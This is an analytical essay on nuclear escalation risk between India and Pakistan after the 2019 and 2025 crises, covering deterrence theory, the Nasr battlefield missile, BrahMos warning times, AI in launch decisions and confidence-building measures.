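India struck 12 days after the Pulwama bombing and 15 days after the killings at Pahalgam. If these crises are typical, Pakistan would have ample time to disperse its nuclear launchers before an Indian attack.

Neither crisis tested whether India could find launchers after they had dispersed. No public evidence shows whether Pakistan dispersed its nuclear launchers in 2019 or 2025. India attacked places whose coordinates it could prepare in advance, despite its army's claims about AI. A search for the trucks that fired Pakistan's conventional Fatah missiles on the last night of the 2025 crisis would have been the closest thing to a test, but Clary's account of India's targets doesn't include any launcher in the field.

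### What each side learned

Many Indians concluded that India could use force without crossing the nuclear threshold. Modi called this a "new normal". In 2025 India struck Pakistan's heartland, then its air bases, and Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. The conclusion is sound for a four-day campaign of missiles and drones, but neither crisis involved an Indian ground offensive, the kind of attack Pakistan built the Nasr to stop. Sood also doubts that the strikes have changed Pakistan's behaviour towards militant groups.

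Akhtar draws the opposite lesson, arguing that Pakistan's deterrent worked because it prevented a general war, while its conventional forces responded to the attack. The first claim is hard to prove because there is little sign that India wanted a general war. The second is convincing for the air battle of 7 May, but much less so for 10 May, when Pakistan's missiles did little visible damage. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that nuclear weapons limited Pakistan's reply, because its leaders had to consider how India might misread each response.

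McClafferty explains the fighting with a framework by the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald. It sorts nuclear crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. In 2025 both governments thought the incentives were weak and their control was good, so they took greater risks with conventional weapons. But the Indians and Pakistanis she interviewed disagreed about how weak those incentives were. That disagreement is dangerous because a country that underestimates its opponent's readiness to use nuclear weapons may escalate far enough to provoke their use.

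Skill and luck are hard to separate in these crises. Sood credits leaders on both sides with managing escalation "rather adeptly", and Clary finds that both calibrated their attacks, even if they sometimes misjudged how the other side would see them. There is good evidence of this restraint. India announced the limits of its first strikes, both air forces kept their crewed aircraft in their own airspace in 2025, and both governments accepted a ceasefire when they could have continued. But no policy ensured that the captured pilot would survive in 2019, or that a missile aimed at Nur Khan would not stray and hit the nuclear headquarters.

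Two crises are also too few to show that the risk is low. If each had carried a one in five chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 64 per cent chance (0.8²) that both ended without it.

The next major attack could lead to heavier fighting. Sood reads Modi's speech after the ceasefire as a warning that India may not limit its opening strikes to militant sites again. Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, compares the two countries' accounts of the crisis because they could shape what happens next. If both governments believe they won in 2025, each may expect the other to back down.

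In November 2025 a car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi killed more than a dozen people. India called it terrorism but did not attack Pakistan, so Modi's policy does not automatically lead to military action. In February 2026 Sood still described the fighting of May 2025 as the latest in the long series of India-Pakistan conflicts. Clary told Dawn that he did not expect another crisis for some time, perhaps several years, but still considered the region "unstable and dangerous".

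## Why either side might use nuclear weapons early

Pakistani leaders who feared that India was about to try to disarm Pakistan might use nuclear weapons early, even if India could not succeed. Indian leaders who expected this would have a reason to strike first.

### The burglar and the threshold

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compares this problem to an armed householder meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, so each has a reason to fire first.

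A simple rule shows when such a fear is strong enough to act on. Let p be the leaders' estimate of the chance that an attack has begun, V the extra loss their country suffers if they wait and the attack is real, and C the loss from launching when there was no attack.

- Expected cost of waiting: p × V.
- Expected cost of launching: (1 − p) × C.
- Launching costs less once p is greater than C ÷ (C + V).

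| Situation | C | V | Launching pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most weapons would survive an attack | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Most weapons would be lost | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Most would be lost, but a needless launch brings full retaliation | 99 | 9 | 92% |

The first two rows show why survivable weapons are so important. A country that can still retaliate tomorrow loses little by waiting, so it can ignore all but the strongest evidence of an attack.

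Schelling's own model, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), gives the same rule. Fear has no effect on either side's choice until it reaches a threshold, and then both attack. Schelling had set out to test whether two sides' fears reinforce each other, and found that in the simplest case they don't. With his example payoffs, the threshold is a 50 per cent chance that the other side will attack. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both still prefer to wait. If one side's chance is 80 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, attacks too.

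Fears can build up gradually if each side also adjusts its warning system. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and a false alarm can lead one side to launch a real attack on the other. Suppose each country accepts a 1 per cent risk of launching by mistake, plus half the risk the other accepts. The risk then climbs from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 per cent and levels off at 2. If each country responded to the other's increases with larger ones, the risk would keep rising.

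### What the rule leaves out

Above all, Pakistan could not destroy all of India's nuclear weapons, so launching on a false alarm would invite retaliation that destroys Pakistan. The table's last row includes this retaliation, and the threshold returns to 92 per cent even though most of Pakistan's weapons are exposed. Retaliation also reduces V, because launching early would keep Pakistan's weapons from being destroyed on the ground but would not save its cities.

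The rule also reduces the choice to launching or waiting, but leaders can disperse their launchers, telephone the other capital or wait another minute for better information. No prime minister will have a reliable figure for p, either.

How leaders interpret an alarm depends heavily on how likely they already thought an attack was. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet nights. If leaders thought the chance of an attack that night was one in 1,000, an alarm should raise it to only 9 per cent. If they thought it was one in ten, the same alarm should raise it to 92 per cent. Pakistan's fear of India's new sensors and missiles could therefore make its leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons after an alarm, even if the warning system had not changed.

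India's calculation differs from Pakistan's because India could absorb a first strike and still retaliate. By destroying Pakistani missiles on the ground, India could prevent the damage they would cause. It could prevent the most damage while most launchers are in their garages, which is also when Pakistan has most to lose by waiting. Once Pakistan has dispersed its launchers, both countries have less reason to strike early.

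### Nasr crews near the front

The short-range Nasr is the Pakistani weapon most likely to face Indian troops directly. A 2016 Carnegie Endowment paper describes it as a "quick response system" that can fire and drive away. Tanks advancing at 20 km/h would need about an hour and a half to reach a crew that had to wait 30 km ahead to hit them. The truck could probably outrun the tanks on an open road, so Indian aircraft and blocked roads are bigger dangers than being overrun.

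For Pakistan's leaders, losing some Nasr launchers would be a poor reason to start a nuclear war. If India destroyed all 24, Pakistan would still have about 146 of its estimated 170 warheads. A launcher crew under attack and out of contact might see more reason to fire, so the risk of early use depends partly on whether the crew could fire without an order.

*A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (Narang 2019) distinguishes the authority to fire nuclear weapons from the physical ability to do so. Narang argues that every nuclear state gives up control of that ability at some point, and that Pakistan would probably do so early in a crisis. In peacetime, Pakistan can keep Nasr warheads in storage under central control. Once it has fitted them and sent the batteries towards the front, few if any locks may prevent a crew from firing, even though the rules still require an order from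 the National Command Authority. Narang cites Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier and former arms control official, as suggesting that Nasr crews must be able to fire if India cuts their communications, since India could otherwise defeat the threat by jamming their radios.

Narang presents this as a hypothesis, and Pakistan could hold the batteries back until late in a war, but the dilemma is real. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas* warns that it may be extremely difficult to build a command system that rules out an accidental or unauthorised launch of battlefield weapons. It also casts doubt on whether India ever put Cold Start into practice. If India did not, Pakistan accepted the risk to counter a plan that India might not use.

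A Pakistani reply in South Asian Voices points out that five defensive army corps would meet an Indian invasion before Pakistan faced any nuclear decision, and two more could reinforce them. On this account, Pakistan would use the Nasr only to prevent the loss of territory or the defeat of its army, and its leaders would not limit themselves to short-range weapons. This makes an early launch by order less likely, but leaves open what a crew cut off from its commanders could do.

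Pakistani officials have given different accounts of when Pakistan would use nuclear weapons. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai told two visiting physicists that it would do so only "if the very existence of Pakistan as a state is at stake", Sood recounts. In 2016 the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said of the country's tactical weapons that "we will not hesitate to use those weapons" if anyone stepped on Pakistani soil, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Asif's threshold is far lower than Kidwai's, though he had an obvious reason to make it sound low.

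### Mistaking a conventional attack for a disarming strike

Some of Pakistan's bases serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so India could damage Pakistan's nuclear arsenal while fighting a conventional air war. Ukraine did similar damage in its conventional war with Russia when its June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields disabled an estimated 10 to 13 bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, according to *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026). Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response, but the Russian government did not.

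That outcome is only partly reassuring, because Russia has thousands of warheads and could lose a dozen bombers without doubting its ability to retaliate. If Pakistan lost 13 aircraft, it could lose more than a third of its 36 nuclear-capable Mirages.

India's choice of targets would give Pakistan some evidence of its intentions. India hit runways and radars in 2025 and would do so again in either a conventional war or a disarming strike, so those attacks should barely change Pakistan's estimate of the chance that a disarming strike has begun. An attack on missile garages should change it much more. If Pakistani leaders put the chance at 5 per cent, and thought India ten times as likely to hit the garages in a disarming strike as in a conventional war, the attack should raise their estimate to about 34 per cent. Several such attacks in one night could raise it above every threshold in the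 table.

Attacks on headquarters would be even harder to interpret. Feroz Khan (2020) writes that linking Pakistan's nuclear command to its conventional command system had been a primary aim since 1998. This helps Pakistan coordinate a war, but an Indian missile aimed at an army headquarters might also cut off nuclear units. Pakistani officers could then read the loss of contact as the start of a disarming strike. They have some reason to, since B.S. Nagal, the former commander of India's nuclear forces, has suggested that India would target those links, according to Narang.

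### Thirty seconds to judge a BrahMos

In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an aide to Pakistan's prime minister, said that when India fired a BrahMos missile at Nur Khan air base, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether it carried a nuclear warhead. Business Today's *When India fired BrahMos at Nur Khan* (2025) reports that he was speaking to the journalist Hamid Mir. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* carries the same remark, and The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025) takes it from a video clip on X. The quotation is well supported, but the claim about the timing is one politician's account, and Pakistan has published no radar data to support it.

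The figure is physically plausible for a BrahMos flying very low, at about 0.95 km a second, towards a radar on a 20 m mast.

- Missile at 10 m: visible from about 27 km, or 29 seconds before it arrives.
- Missile at 50 m: visible from about 41 km, or 43 seconds.

Pakistan would have had more time if a radar aircraft had detected the missile or if the missile had flown higher. But radar cannot show whether a warhead is nuclear, so even five minutes of warning would not have let Pakistan answer Sanaullah's question.

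India describes BrahMos as a conventional missile. CISS's *Crisis by Confusion* argues that the missile, with a payload of 200 to 300 kg, could carry a compact nuclear warhead of a kind India has tested. But there is no public evidence that India has fitted one, and SIPRI assigns no nuclear warheads to BrahMos.

Pakistan did not need to know within 45 seconds whether the missile was nuclear. One missile heading for one air base could not destroy the country's arsenal, so Pakistan lost almost nothing by waiting for the impact. Fifty missiles heading for garrisons and tunnels would be a much more serious warning, even if all of them were conventional. Pakistan can therefore learn more from the number of missiles and their targets than from the payload.

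On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos missile that flew 124 km into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, in Punjab. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan tracked it and did not retaliate. India acknowledged the launch two days later, blaming a technical malfunction during maintenance. That August, it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures.

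Kidwai has called the launch a deliberate attempt to gauge Pakistan's response, according to CISS. The dismissals are more consistent with an accident, although they don't prove it was one. CISS also argues that if the missile had caused casualties, the pressure to retaliate might have been overwhelming. The timing was at least as lucky as the lack of casualties, because March 2022 was a quiet month. On the night of 9–10 May 2025, when Pakistan was already reporting Indian missiles, its officers would have had little reason to think another one was a mistake.

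### Where AI fits into five minutes

The table divides a five-minute missile flight among the four stages of a decision to launch on warning. An early-warning radar might need 110 seconds to detect a missile and plot its course. The other times in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | Seconds | How AI could help | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 110 | Picks out a missile from clutter sooner | Reports a launch that has not happened |
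| Assessment | 60 | Compares several sensors at once | Treats routine movements as an attack |
| Consultation | 90 | Summarises the evidence for leaders | Recommends a response they don't question |
| Order | 40 | Finds a working communication link | Accepts or passes on a forged message |

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 SIPRI paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, argues that AI may affect nuclear decisions even if it has no role in the launch system, because it shapes how leaders see the war. Software can predict well where a ballistic missile will land, because physics determines its path, but it is much less reliable at inferring why someone fired it. The paper also warns of automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer without checking it, which is hardest to resist when time is short.

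*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a second SIPRI report, adds that there have been too few nuclear crises to provide much training data, and that an enemy could corrupt the data that exist. False information can also reach leaders through the news. Wan describes how television channels in both countries broadcast AI-generated material in May 2025, including false reports of captured territory.

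Faster software could still make a mistaken launch less likely if it gave leaders more time to consult. If AI cut assessment from 60 seconds to 10, they could have 140 seconds to consult instead of 90. But the government could instead use the saved time to adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. Su and colleagues think Sanaullah's remark suggests that Pakistan has a significant incentive to use AI to respond faster. Abdul Moiz Khan of CISS writes that Pakistan could consider launch on warning in response to India's deployed warheads.

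Software alone could not give Pakistan that option. Pakistan stores its warheads separately, so saving 50 seconds would not matter until it kept complete weapons ready to fire, and deciding to do that would be far more dangerous than the software.

AI would be most useful as a second opinion. If an alarm raised leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack from 10 to 92 per cent, but a second, equally reliable and fully independent system detected nothing, the estimate should fall back to 10 per cent. Two systems that share a radar or training data would not provide that protection.

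### The case that leaders would wait

Sood argues that Indian and Pakistani leaders have been more restrained in nuclear matters than outsiders recognise. During the 1999 fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir, Pakistan's foreign secretary warned that Pakistan would use "any weapon in our arsenal", but within two days a spokesman said the warning had not referred to nuclear weapons. India ordered its aircraft not to cross the Line of Control. In 2002, with nearly a million soldiers facing each other, both governments still gave notice of their missile tests. Brajesh Mishra, then India's national security adviser, later said he had been fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if India crossed the border, but thought actual use "uncertain, perhaps doubtful".

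There is also a good argument that "use it or lose it" is overstated. Hooey, writing in the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, applies the phrase to Pakistan and adds that having major cities near the border makes first use more appealing. But a government that fires its weapons for fear of losing them gives up the threat that protects those cities. India would also have great difficulty finding every launcher, so Pakistan would not have to choose between using all its weapons and losing them all. Narang, who takes India's interest in a disarming strike seriously, puts the risk of an unprovoked surprise attack by India at essentially zero.

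This view is more convincing than the alarming one when leaders in Islamabad or Delhi make a deliberate decision. It is less convincing for Nasr crews and false alarms, where leaders may not be fully in control or may be acting on bad information. The historical record comes from crises in which waiting carried little risk, because India did not invade Pakistan or set out to destroy its nuclear launchers in any of them. Akhtar also warns that India now tests the lower levels of escalation because it assumes Pakistan will absorb the punishment. Each restrained Pakistani response makes that assumption look safer.

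### Notifications, hotlines and pledges

India and Pakistan already have several agreements meant to prevent misunderstandings.

| Measure | What it does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 agreement | Bans attacks on listed nuclear installations | Not known to cover missile bases or warhead stores |
| 2005 agreement | Requires notice of ballistic missile tests | Leaves out cruise missiles |
| 2007 agreement | Aims to reduce risks from nuclear weapon accidents | Not written for conventional missiles |
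| Military hotline | Connects the two heads of military operations | Works only if someone answers |

Extending test notifications to cruise missiles would take little effort and would cover BrahMos and Babur. But it would not have helped in 2022, because nobody can give advance notice of an accidental launch. A duty to report any stray missile at once, whatever its payload, would be more useful. Officers would need the authority to report it without waiting for ministers, since the missile might land within minutes. In wartime the other side might not believe the report.

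India also has an interest in making such warnings credible. In a 1960 essay, reprinted as Schelling (2005), Schelling called for enemies to cooperate militarily to make war less likely. He compares them to distrustful partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. India could, for example, give Pakistan the flight path of a stray missile, even if that revealed something about how its BrahMos missiles perform.

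An Indian promise not to strike nuclear sites would address the most dangerous kind of misreading, in which Pakistan mistakes a conventional attack for an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons. However, Pakistan would have to disclose where the sites are, and it could then shelter conventional missiles there. India could instead keep its own list of garrisons, tunnels and command posts to avoid, with a safety margin around each, and tell Pakistan only that the list exists. Pakistan could not verify the list, but in a war it would see whether India kept to it. If Pakistan fired Fatah missiles from a listed garrison, India would probably drop the restriction.

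Pakistan endorsed the 2024 summit declaration that calls for human control over nuclear use, and India has since taken a similar position at the UN. These pledges rule out a machine that launches by itself, which neither country is known to want. They do little to stop a leader from ordering a launch because a computer has misclassified a conventional attack as a nuclear one. SIPRI's proposals for military AI address this risk more directly, for example by checking information against several systems and training operators to challenge the software's recommendations. Both countries could adopt these measures without negotiating with each other or revealing where their weapons are.
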